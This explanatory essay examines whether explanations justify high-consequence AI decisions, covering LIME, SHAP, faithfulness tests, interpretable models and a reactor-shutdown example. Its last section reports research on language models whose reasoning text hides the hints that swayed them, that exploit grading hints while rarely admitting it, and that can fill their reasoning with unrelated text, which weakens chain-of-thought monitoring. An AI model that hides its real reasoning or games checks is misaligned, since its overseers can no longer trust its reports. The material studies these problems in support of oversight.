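# Justifying high-consequence AI decisions beyond explainability

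## Why AI decisions are explained and what severe consequences add

Explainable AI (XAI) is a branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can understand, why an AI system produced a given output. Much of the demand for it comes from the use of neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights learned from data. Neural networks now help to diagnose disease, screen loan applications and steer vehicles. The engineers who build them know the inputs and outputs but often cannot explain how the network gets from one to the other.

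Explanations of AI outputs have many uses, but even a clear, believable explanation may not give an engineer good enough reason to act on the output. This problem is pressing for high-consequence decisions, meaning those whose failure can cause death, serious injury or large irreversible harm.

### What counts as an explanation

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) define an explanation as a description, which a person can understand, of how a decision-maker went from particular inputs to a particular conclusion. A general description of how credit scoring works would not qualify. They add that a useful explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently or two different cases came out the same. A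 rejected loan applicant might want to know whether her income counted against her, whether a higher income would have got her the loan, and why a neighbour on the same salary got one.

An investigator can answer all three questions without tracing the computation. To find out whether race affected a loan decision, the investigator can change only the applicant's race in the input and run the system again. Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare this with human decisions, which people explain without knowing how signals travelled through the brain.

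A system is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to it. This differs from a system that is obscure only because a company guards it as a trade secret, which disclosure would fix. Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that a developer could print every weight and intermediate value in a neural network, but for all but the most trivial problems the printout would be useless to a human reader.

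Designers can respond by building an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. *What explainable AI is, why it matters*, a guest post on the OECD's AI site, gives linear regression and decision trees as examples. Alternatively, they can keep the opaque system and add a post hoc explanation, in which a second method accounts for an output after the fact. Two widely used methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each input feature contributed to an output. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, observe that simple models are hard to build for text and images, and they regard post hoc accounts as rationalisations. Sheh and Monteath note that many different accounts can fit the same output, but only one matches the process that produced it, and a reader may be unable to tell whether they have that one.

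### What people use explanations for

The most familiar purpose of explaining AI decisions is to find faults. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* discusses a network that two researchers built to infer sexual orientation from photographs of faces. They wanted to know whether it could be inferred from the shape of a face. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affected the output, highlighted make-up and hair style instead. A network can have a fault like this and still score highly on accuracy.

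Repairing a system usually takes more than locating the error. Sheh and Monteath imagine an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Its operators would want to know which features of the image led to the error. They would also want to know how the training data caused it, since that might help them find where else the system will go wrong and how to fix it.

A third use of explanations is to contest a decision. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must give reasons, so that the defendant can spot and challenge an error. People demand that banks explain automated loan refusals for the same reason. The drafters of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, debated a right to explanation. According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, the final version requires explanation only in very limited contexts.

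Explanations can also protect a person's autonomy. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, describe an opaque system that recommends a course of chemotherapy to a patient and their clinician. The recommendation may rest on a judgement about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life. If neither of them can tell whether it does, the patient's consent is less informed than it seems.

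Finally, scientists use explanations to learn about the world. Sullivan's example is a network that was better than dermatologists at telling melanomas from healthy moles, but only on white skin because its training images were biased. A saliency map can show which pigment patterns the network relied on, and researchers can compare those patterns with existing medical knowledge about melanoma.

In practice, these purposes get very unequal attention. In Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, Jessica Newman reports on interviews in 2020 with roughly 30 people connected with 20 organisations that used explanation methods. Most of the methods helped the organisations' own engineers sanity-check their models, and few reached the people the systems affected. Newman also describes students in England who learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly by their schools' past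 results, which favoured rich schools. The students understood the method well enough, and they protested in the streets. She concludes that explainability may be necessary for trust but is unlikely to be sufficient.

People do not demand explanations for everything. Explaining takes time, so while a newly qualified doctor must justify diagnoses to a senior colleague, an experienced one mostly just sees patients. Doshi-Velez and colleagues find that society expects an explanation when a decision has affected someone else, knowing whether it was wrong has some value, and there is some reason to suspect that it was. In law, that value usually lies in assigning blame and compensating the injured. This suits a dispute about something that has already happened, but it is less suited to deciding, before anything has gone wrong, whether to put a system in charge of a dangerous process.

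### Believing an output and acting on it

Véliz and colleagues distinguish epistemic justification, which is good grounds for believing that an output is correct, from normative justification, which is good grounds for acting on it, given who may be harmed. If a very reliable opaque system diagnoses cancer, the clinician may have epistemic justification for believing the diagnosis, but she does not yet have normative justification for giving chemotherapy. The patient may be frail, or may prefer a shorter life without the treatment, and a more accurate diagnosis would not settle whether to treat. Véliz and colleagues are replying to two philosophers who hold that reliability alone can supply epistemic justification, a view known as computational reliabilism. Véliz and colleagues also warn that the two kinds of justification can overlap, because a diagnostic system may have somebody's idea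 of a normal body built into it.

Babic and colleagues argue that explaining how an AI system works does not justify its use. One of their cases is a system that predicts when a patient will die. Explaining how it reached the date would not settle whether the patient should be told. Another is a system that allocates donor organs, where the resulting pattern of who lives and who waits needs to be defended. They also imagine a perfectly transparent organ-allocation rule that is fair except that it gives lower priority to anyone who drives a red sports car. Understanding this rule destroys trust in it. They conclude that people can trust a reliable system whose use is morally justified, even if nobody can explain how it works.

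*Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues for the opposing view, based on the outcomes of decisions and the fairness of procedures. It argues that AI should not largely take over a decision and leave people only to check its outputs. It accepts that opaque systems may support high-risk decisions, provided that someone can explain the resulting decision. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the machine's calculation or the choice people make with its help needs explaining. Babic and colleagues seem right that explaining the calculation does not justify the decision, but the people affected may still have a claim to reasons.

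### Three routes to accountability

Explanation is one of three tools that Doshi-Velez and colleagues compare for holding AI systems accountable. They think it is best suited to problems that nobody has fully specified, where the objectives are unclear and the inputs may be wrong. Explanation takes engineering work, and it can also lead to worse decisions. A designer who insists on outputs that can be explained may have to give up some accuracy, and a user may reject the better of two answers because the worse one is easier to defend.

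The second tool is empirical evidence, which measures how a system performs overall. An automatic landing system might have fewer safety incidents than human pilots, or a diagnostic aid might reduce deaths. Some faults show up only in these measurements, such as a loan system approving more men than women when other factors are equal. But a statistic about thousands of cases cannot establish whether one particular decision was at fault. The method suits problems where people can define a good outcome exactly and can wait for some bad outcomes to occur so that they can count them. Waiting is hard to accept when those outcomes are severe.

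Theoretical guarantees are mathematical proofs that a system has some property. Doshi-Velez and colleagues give the example of encryption, which people trust because of the proofs behind it, without asking for an explanation or a track record. They call such guarantees the gold standard for any problem that can be described completely in mathematics, along with its solution, but say that most problems can't be.

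Severe consequences raise the standard of evidence for AI decisions, but they don't necessarily increase the need for explanation, because the tool that can meet that standard depends on the problem. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023), a survey of research on AI-assisted decisions, lists aircraft collision systems alongside music recommendation and postcode sorting as uses that may not need explanations. Although a failure to avert a mid-air collision kills people and a bad song recommendation hurts nobody, long validation in real use could make explanations unnecessary for the collision system too. Nobody can test a self-driving car in every situation that a road will produce, so understanding the system's decisions may help to fill the gap.

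### Why higher stakes demand stronger evidence

The classic argument that the standard of evidence should rise with the consequences of error comes from the philosophy of science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that because no evidence ever proves a scientific hypothesis completely, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that this judgment depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

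One reply is that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can leave others to decide whether to accept it. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. But being 90 per cent confident of something is arguably different from accepting a claim about one's confidence.

Douglas gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by showing that scientists run inductive risk long before they have a probability to report. Inductive risk, a term she takes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Her example is research on dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, in which toxicologists dose rats and test whether they develop significantly more cancers than undosed rats. A stricter significance test yields fewer false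 alarms but more missed effects. False alarms lead to needless regulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects leave the public exposed. Choosing a test therefore already involves a trade-off between these two harms.

Even reading microscope slides involves such choices. Pathologists examined the same rat liver slides from one influential dioxin study in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. In 1990 a panel of seven settled its disagreements by majority vote. A decision-maker who receives only the final figure cannot undo the judgements that went into it.

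Researchers can reduce both kinds of error at once only by using a better test, and better tests are expensive. Douglas cites a cost of about $3 million for a single two-year study of 200 rats. The severity of the possible mistake justifies the expense of getting stronger evidence.

Sullivan extends the argument to opaque models. She argues that as the stakes rise, researchers need more independent evidence that a model's patterns are real features of the world, and more assurance that any explanation they extract matches how the model works. However, she is writing about using models to understand phenomena and explicitly sets deployment aside. Someone who wants to run a machine safely could accept her demand for more evidence and still ask whether her demand about explanations applies.

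### The reactor

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a neural network reads the temperatures, pressures and flow rates in a reactor and decides from moment to moment whether to shut it down. The objection that one can report a probability and leave the decision to others does not apply here, because the reactor either keeps running or stops.

Let p be the probability, given the current readings, that the reactor is in a dangerous state. A shutdown when all is well has a cost, C_needless, mostly in lost production. Carrying on when the danger is real has a much larger cost, C_missed. Correct choices cost nothing. The expected cost of shutting down is then (1 − p) × C_needless, and the expected cost of carrying on is p × C_missed. Carrying on is the cheaper choice only if

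p < C_needless / (C_needless + C_missed).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general form of this rule, and *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) derives the version used here. If a needless shutdown means a loss of 1 unit and a missed danger a loss of 9,999, the threshold for shutting down is a 1 in 10,000 probability of danger. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, the reactor is 99.9 per cent likely to be fine, but the operator should still stop it, because carrying on has an expected loss of about 10 units, against about 1 for stopping. Elkan makes the same point with a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

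A low threshold also makes small errors matter. In one example from Yamin and colleagues, a college assigns a loss of 100 to unneeded academic support and 1,000 to a missed dropout, which gives a threshold of 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. For most students, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the estimate won't change the decision, but at the reactor an error of that size can change the decision from stopping to continuing.

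The rule does not specify how to set the costs. Yamin and colleagues tested language models on problems with one of the costs missing, and counted a refusal to choose as the right answer because the threshold cannot be calculated without both. Setting C_missed requires putting a figure on deaths and injuries, and how a society settles on a tolerable level of risk is a moral and political question. The costs should affect the threshold but not the estimate of p, because high stakes are not evidence about whether the reactor is in danger. The small models in these tests often changed their stated probabilities when the payoffs were included.

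The plant's safety requirement limits the network's probability of failure on demand, the chance that a protective system fails when it is needed, to 1 in 10,000. This equals the threshold only because of the costs chosen above. The threshold is the probability of danger at which stopping the reactor becomes the better choice. It applies to a single moment, when nobody yet knows whether there is danger. The probability of failure on demand is the share of real dangers in which the network leaves the reactor running. Doubling the cost of lost production would roughly double the threshold but leave the safety requirement unchanged.

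A network can also satisfy one requirement but not the other. A network that shut the reactor down every minute would never miss a danger, but the plant would produce nothing. Another might apply the right threshold to badly wrong estimates of p and miss one emergency in ten.

Suppose the network keeps the reactor running, and a post hoc explanation lists steady pressure and a falling temperature as the main factors. The shift chemist finds this explanation sensible, but she still does not know whether the probability of danger is below 1 in 10,000, or whether the network would act in at least 9,999 of the next 10,000 real emergencies. What would entitle an operator to rely on this network?

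## Post hoc explanations and interpretable models

The shift chemist's list of main factors is typical of what LIME and SHAP produce. Both methods change the readings, record how the output changes, and estimate from this how much each reading mattered, without needing access to the network's internals. The chemist can use the list only if those estimates are right.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), a way to explain any model using only its inputs and outputs. A curve looks almost straight if you zoom in far enough, so a linear formula may approximate the model near one particular input. An engineer at the reactor would find that formula as follows.

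1. Perturb the input. Make perhaps 5,000 altered copies of the current readings, each with a slightly different temperature, pressure and flow rate.
2. Query the model. Run the network on every copy and record the probability of danger that comes out.
3. Weight the copies. Give each copy a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the real readings and σ sets how fast the weight falls off. A copy at distance 2σ gets a weight of only about 0.02.
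4. Fit a linear model. Choose the coefficients that minimise the sum, over all copies, of weight × (network's output − linear model's output)². The engineer can also cap the number of readings that the formula uses.

The coefficients are the explanation. If the temperature coefficient is 0.002, each extra degree adds about 0.2 percentage points to the network's probability of danger, as long as the reactor stays close to its present state. Altered copies of a text have words removed, and altered copies of an image have patches greyed out.

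LIME is most useful when it exposes a fault in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94 per cent of the test posts correctly. The accuracy score did not reveal the problem, but LIME showed that the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

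Ribeiro and colleagues also conceded that a model that curves sharply even close to the input may have no faithful linear explanation. The engineer can check how well the formula fits the altered copies, but it is harder to know whether the copies describe states the reactor could be in. In a sealed vessel, temperature and pressure tend to rise together, so a copy with a high temperature and a low pressure may describe an impossible state, and the network's output there may mean very little.

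### SHAP

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint cost or gain among the people who produced it. Babic and colleagues illustrate the rule with a shared taxi that costs $20. If Alice books first, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books first, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Alice's share is the average of what she adds to the cost in the two orders, (10 + 5) / 2 = $7.50. Bob's is (10 + 15) / 2 = $12.50, and the two shares add up to the fare.

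In SHAP, the input features take the place of the passengers. Let v(J) be the model's average output when the features in a set J keep their actual values and all the others vary as they do in the data. With d features, the score of feature j is

Φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ],

where the sum runs over every set J that leaves out j. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in J come before j. The scores add up to the difference between this output and the average output. With 20 readings there are 524,288 such sets for each reading, so programs often estimate the scores from a sample.

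Even exact scores can mislead. Suppose a danger score depends on a valve and a pump. The score is 1 when the valve is open, whether or not the pump is running. When the valve is closed, the score is 0 if the pump is running and 4 if it has stopped. All four combinations are equally common, so the average score is 1.5.

When the valve is open and the pump is running, fixing the valve first moves the average from 1.5 to 1, a change of −0.5. Fixing it after the pump moves the average from 0.5 to 1, a change of +0.5. The valve therefore gets a SHAP score of zero and the pump gets −0.5, although the open valve determines the result whether or not the pump is running. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives other examples in which the only relevant feature scores zero. The scores are calculated correctly, but they measure departures from an average over all situations,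 and an operator will probably read them as a ranking of what matters now.

### The limits of local explanations

LIME and SHAP are both local, meaning they explain one output at a time. Suppose a model gives an input x the score (x − 5)². The score is 4 at both x = 3 and x = 7, but the slope, 2(x − 5), is −4 at x = 3 and +4 at x = 7. Local explanations would correctly show that increasing x lowers the score at x = 3 and raises it at x = 7. If the score measures danger, an operator who relied on the explanation for x = 3 and increased x at 7 would increase the danger.

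*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if it narrows down how the model might behave on other inputs, beyond what the output alone reveals. The paper proves that a slope is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is a smooth function, because a smooth function can have any slope at one point and do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP scores are likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. Collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help.

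The same methods become informative once the user knows that the model is simple enough. Suppose the operator in the example above knows that the slope changes by at most 2 per unit of x. A slope of −4 at x = 3 then guarantees that the score keeps falling until x = 5. The operator has no such limit for an unrestricted neural network. Local explanations therefore support firm conclusions mainly about models that were already fairly simple, even though the methods are promoted as working on any model.

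### Tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the output. The best-known early test of it concerned saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the maps. They also trained networks on data with shuffled labels. A map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal in both tests.

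Maps from plain gradients, which measure how much each pixel affects the score, changed when the weights became random, and so did maps from GradCAM. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. A viewer would have found them convincing because they outlined the object in the picture.

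This result looks less damning now than it did in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that Guided Backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, so whether a method fails depends partly on the task. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network, not that the map is right. Researchers still run the test as a minimum check, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) did on 200 chest X-rays.

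In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that decided purely by race or sex but were designed to produce innocent-looking explanations. They used three datasets, on reoffending, crime rates and credit. In the main version of the attack, LIME no longer ranked the sensitive feature first in 91 to 100 per cent of cases, and SHAP no longer did so in 84 to 100 per cent. A second version fooled SHAP less often, in 67 to 71 per cent of cases. The models built to fool LIME made exactly the same decisions as openly biased ones, while those built to fool SHAP matched them 75 to 91 per cent of the time. The study provides little evidence of how often honest developers get misleading explanations, but it means that a regulator cannot clear a vendor's model based on a LIME or SHAP report.

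Newer tests measure ordinary error. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) applied SHAP and LIME to an interpretable model whose true feature importances were known. On a scale where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation, a common version of SHAP scored 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. LIME scored about 0.63 regardless of sample size and found about six of the ten most important features.

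*Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026) applied SHAP to a network in which some inputs had no working connection to the next layer and so could not affect the result. On average, 47 per cent of the inputs that SHAP marked as relevant were disconnected in this way. Their exact SHAP scores would be zero, so the error comes from estimating the scores from samples.

Results also vary with the data. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) tested SHAP and LIME on groups of models that fit the same data about equally well. Both methods had a 6 per cent rate of faithfulness violations on Californian house prices. On wine quality, which the models predicted from 11 correlated chemical measurements, the rate rose to 26 per cent for SHAP and 20 per cent for LIME. A reactor's readings are also correlated. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution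 Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores in a language model with the effects of adjusting 116 internal features. The sizes of the scores and effects were only weakly correlated (0.26 to 0.28), and SHAP did not reliably predict the direction of the effect.

These methods do much better than random guessing, but an error rate of one in five is too high for the chemist, even though a developer hunting for bugs can tolerate it.

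Researchers also don't agree on how to score faithfulness. Suppose a network shuts down a reactor whenever either of two alarms rings. Both are ringing, and an explanation of the shutdown names only the first. One common measure, sufficiency, tests whether the decision stands when only the named feature is kept. The first alarm alone still triggers a shutdown, so the explanation scores well. Another, comprehensiveness, tests whether the decision changes when the named feature is removed. The same explanation scores badly on this measure because the second alarm still triggers a shutdown.

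Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that these two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the choice of measure should suit the explanation's purpose. For example, a chemist who suspects a faulty sensor needs to know whether the decision would be the same without that reading, and comprehensiveness comes closer to measuring this. Testers must also replace any feature they remove, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the choice of replacement, such as noise or a plausible fill-in, changes which explanation method comes out best.

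In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) ran four explanation methods on the same prediction about the same person and got four different answers. They also found more than 100 counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, for each person in a credit dataset. They argue that no fact about a complicated model determines which explanation is true. This does little harm when a plant investigates its own network, but a company defending a decision can pick whichever explanation is hardest to challenge.

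### Interpretable models

Problems like these led the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin to argue in a 2019 article that people should stop explaining opaque models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. Günther and colleagues quote her as calling post hoc explanations "misleading and often wrong". According to Slack and colleagues, she objects that such explanations need not be faithful to the model and may report correlations instead of the original computation.

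A strong argument for her view starts from a premise that Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted, that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the model completely. An explanation simpler than the model must then be wrong about it somewhere, and the user does not know where. An interpretable model avoids this problem because it is its own explanation. If the reactor ran on a short decision tree, the chemist could read every branch and might notice, before the plant started, that one branch ignored the flow rate.

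Rudin denies that interpretable models have to be less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Whether they are seems to depend on the data. For data in tables, such as survey answers or sensor readings, the loss of accuracy may be small. The study of cardiovascular screening found that the reported accuracy was explained by target leakage, where some inputs give away the answer, and not by the type of model. Many different models can also fit one dataset about equally well, so one of them may be simple. Babic and colleagues support interpretable models where developers can build them, but warn that a simple model as good as the complex one can be very hard to find and may not exist.

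Images, sound and text are more difficult. A rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader, and people struggle to say what makes a picture a picture of a cat. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) cites an opaque system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins thinks it would be a mistake to ban the system because its decisions can't be explained. He also claims that it cannot cause harm. That claim is too strong because, as he admits in a footnote, operators may stop listening for the signs themselves.

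Some researchers are trying to build interpretability into models for images and text. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier designed to show how much each patch of a picture contributed to the result. Its maps changed strongly when the researchers randomised its weights, as they should. A doctor could use such a map to see which part of a scan mattered, but not which feature of that part mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes training models on texts with missing words, so that removing words later to explain an output does not create unfamiliar input. Both designs make explanations more trustworthy, but neither produces a model whose whole calculation a person could follow. Waiting for larger models may not help either, since *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*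 (2026) reports that they are not consistently better at producing explanations that point to the right place.

### The regress argument

Where no interpretable model is good enough, people fall back on post hoc explanation. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that this only moves the problem of trust from the model to the program that explains it. Suppose a doctor uses an opaque system A to diagnose skin cancer, and a second program P produces a heat map to show how A reached its answer. The doctor has no reason to believe that the heat map shows how A works unless she has some reason to trust P. If she needs to understand a program to trust it, she also needs an explanation of P, and then an explanation of whatever explains P.

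Robbins (2025) makes a similar point in *When is Explainable AI Useful?* He compares a post hoc explanation to a translation from a language that nobody can read, and says that it adds a second opaque process to the first. This isn't quite right about LIME, because anyone can follow and repeat its calculation. But the step from "this linear formula fits the altered copies" to "this is why the network gave that output" needs support.

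One way to stop the regress is to test P where the right answer is known, as the cardiovascular study did with SHAP and LIME. The doctor could then trust P for its record without understanding it. But this concedes much of Durán and Jongsma's position, since they hold that people can trust A itself for its reliability. The test is also least convincing for complicated models, where it matters most. Researchers know the right answer only for models they can already read, and Günther and colleagues proved that a method can be informative about simple models but uninformative about complicated ones.

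### What a faithful explanation would settle

Even if all of these problems were solved and every explanation were perfectly faithful, an explanation would not necessarily justify the decision. The organ-allocation rule that penalises drivers of red sports cars is fully transparent, and seeing how it works gives a patient a good reason to reject it.

This counts in favour of explanations, because without one the penalty might have gone unnoticed for years. A faithful explanation works well for revealing a reason to distrust a system, as LIME did with the newsgroup posts. It is much weaker as proof that a system deserves trust, because a system can use sensible factors and still give a wrong answer.

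Robbins's 2019 paper raises a different objection, which he names after the novel *Catch-22*. Suppose a bank's system rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant is short and lives in a mostly black neighbourhood. A bank officer can overturn this decision, but only because she already knows that height and race are unacceptable reasons. If the explanation cites the applicant's debts and income, she can approve the decision because she knows that those reasons are acceptable. Robbins argues that if the bank already knows which considerations should count, it can write them into an ordinary program and does not need machine learning.

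He considers the case of an unfamiliar reason, such as a medical system basing a diagnosis partly on a particular eye colour. The doctor could not say whether this was acceptable, so the explanation would not justify the diagnosis. It might prompt researchers to test whether eye colour is linked to the disease. If it is, programmers can add it to an ordinary program, so again they do not need the opaque system.

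Babic and colleagues reply that people may know the right considerations without knowing how much weight each should have. A law school might agree to judge applicants only on college grades and admission test scores, but not know which combination picks out the most talented students. Machine learning can find that combination from data. Another gap in the argument is that the bank officer's ability to recognise a bad reason doesn't mean she could have listed all the good ones in advance.

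The reply shows that machine learning can still be useful. It gives less support to opaque models, since a linear regression could find the weights for two scores and anyone could read the result. An opaque model is worth using only when the considerations interact in ways that a simple formula cannot capture. But then a list of considerations omits how the model combined them, which is the part most likely to be wrong.

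The reactor is a case of this kind. Everyone at the plant already knows that temperature, pressure and flow rate are the right readings to use. Robbins points out in a later paper that a doctor can check an opaque diagnosis of skin cancer with a biopsy and so doesn't need an explanation. The chemist has no such check, because she can find out that the network was wrong to keep the reactor running only by letting it run. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would show her only that the network used the right readings. The network could use them every time and still miss one emergency in a thousand, which is ten times as many as the plant's safety requirement allows.

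## The stated reasoning and internal workings of language models

The reactor's network produces only a probability. A language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write out its reasoning in ordinary English before it answers. If the plant used one to read the sensor log and advise on shutdowns, the chemist could read this text instead of a list of SHAP scores. Researchers can also use mechanistic interpretability, which means looking inside the network for the parts that represent particular ideas and testing what those parts do. Both approaches seem to offer more than the post hoc methods, since the reasoning text comes before the answer and mechanistic interpretability examines the network's own calculation.

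### Testing reasoning text with hints

Developers train reasoning models to write long reasoning texts, called chains of thought, mostly by rewarding correct final answers. This encourages useful text, but does not directly encourage an accurate account of how the model reached its answer.

Researchers test its faithfulness by inserting hints. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice medical question with B. The experimenter asks again, adding that an expert thinks the answer is C, and the model switches to C. Nothing else in the question changed, so the hint probably caused the switch. The experimenter then checks whether the reasoning text mentions the expert. The faithfulness rate is

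(answers changed by a hint where the text mentions the hint) / (all answers changed by a hint).

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reports this experiment with six kinds of hint. Some were innocent, such as the user's opinion, and others amounted to cheating, such as a look at the grading program. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), when a hint changed the model's answer, the reasoning mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a reader can't take a thorough explanation as a sign of a faithful one. When further training led models to exploit the hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

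Young ran the test on 12 models with publicly available weights, again including DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of the six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. The highest rate is far above the two that Chen and colleagues reported, but that model's reasoning still left out about one in ten of the hints that influenced its answers.

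These rates are inexact because they depend on the scoring method. Young scored the same 10,276 cases by three methods and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that gave someone's opinion, two of the methods agreed little more often than they would by chance. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers may omit it because they are short. Either way, a doctor who sees only the final answer gets much less information than a developer who can read the reasoning.

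Models also give unfaithful reasoning without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it on unmodified standard questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and argues for it differently each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than ordinary ones, but not entirely faithful.

### Why reasoning text is useful and may not stay so

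In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations argue that a model's stated reasoning can leave things out and still help people catch serious faults. Models that cheat on a task often write something like "Let's hack" first, and a second program can scan for such statements.

Their main argument rests on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. Each time a transformer produces a fragment of text, information passes once through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it down and reads it back in. Any calculation with more steps than the stack allows must therefore pass through the written text. The text works like scrap paper in long multiplication, and for now people can mostly read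 it.

The argument for monitoring a model's written reasoning covers only tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing out intermediate steps. Models may still write out their reasoning on easier tasks, but Korbak and colleagues list several ways that this tendency, or the readability of the text, could disappear. More training that rewards only correct answers could let the text drift away from normal English. Developers might reward reasoning that looks tidy or inoffensive, which would make it less faithful. New designs might let models reason at length in internal numbers without writing anything. They conclude that where a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, monitoring "does not by itself produce strong evidence of safety".

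The chemist's question may be easy enough for a language model to answer without writing out its reasoning. If the model can judge from a dozen readings whether to stop the reactor without doing so, then any reasoning it does write, however sensible, does not show that the judgement depended on it.

More tasks now fall into this group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's account of how it tested the model and what risks it found, reports that Astra could do many more tasks with reasoning switched off than earlier models could. Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold.

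OpenAI also measured how much the reasoning text reveals. A second model read the text and judged, for example, whether an inserted hint had influenced the answer. The score multiplies the share of influenced cases that the second model caught by the share of uninfluenced cases that it correctly cleared. Catching 80 per cent and clearing 90 per cent gives a score of 0.72, while flagging every case gives zero. Astra scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most text lengths. It also tended to write shorter texts and sometimes wrote none.

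Most of the gap closed when Astra wrote at length, but one of the exceptions was a set of health questions that tested the influence of a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of the opinion. Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the opinion more often than its predecessor's did, the reverse of the pattern Young found. No rule about whether to trust the reasoning or the final answer seems to hold across models.

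Astra is also much better at following instructions about the form and content of its reasoning. In reasoning texts of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (word fragments), it followed 60.9 per cent of such instructions, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one test, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug and then answered correctly, so the text gave a reader no information about how it reached the answer.

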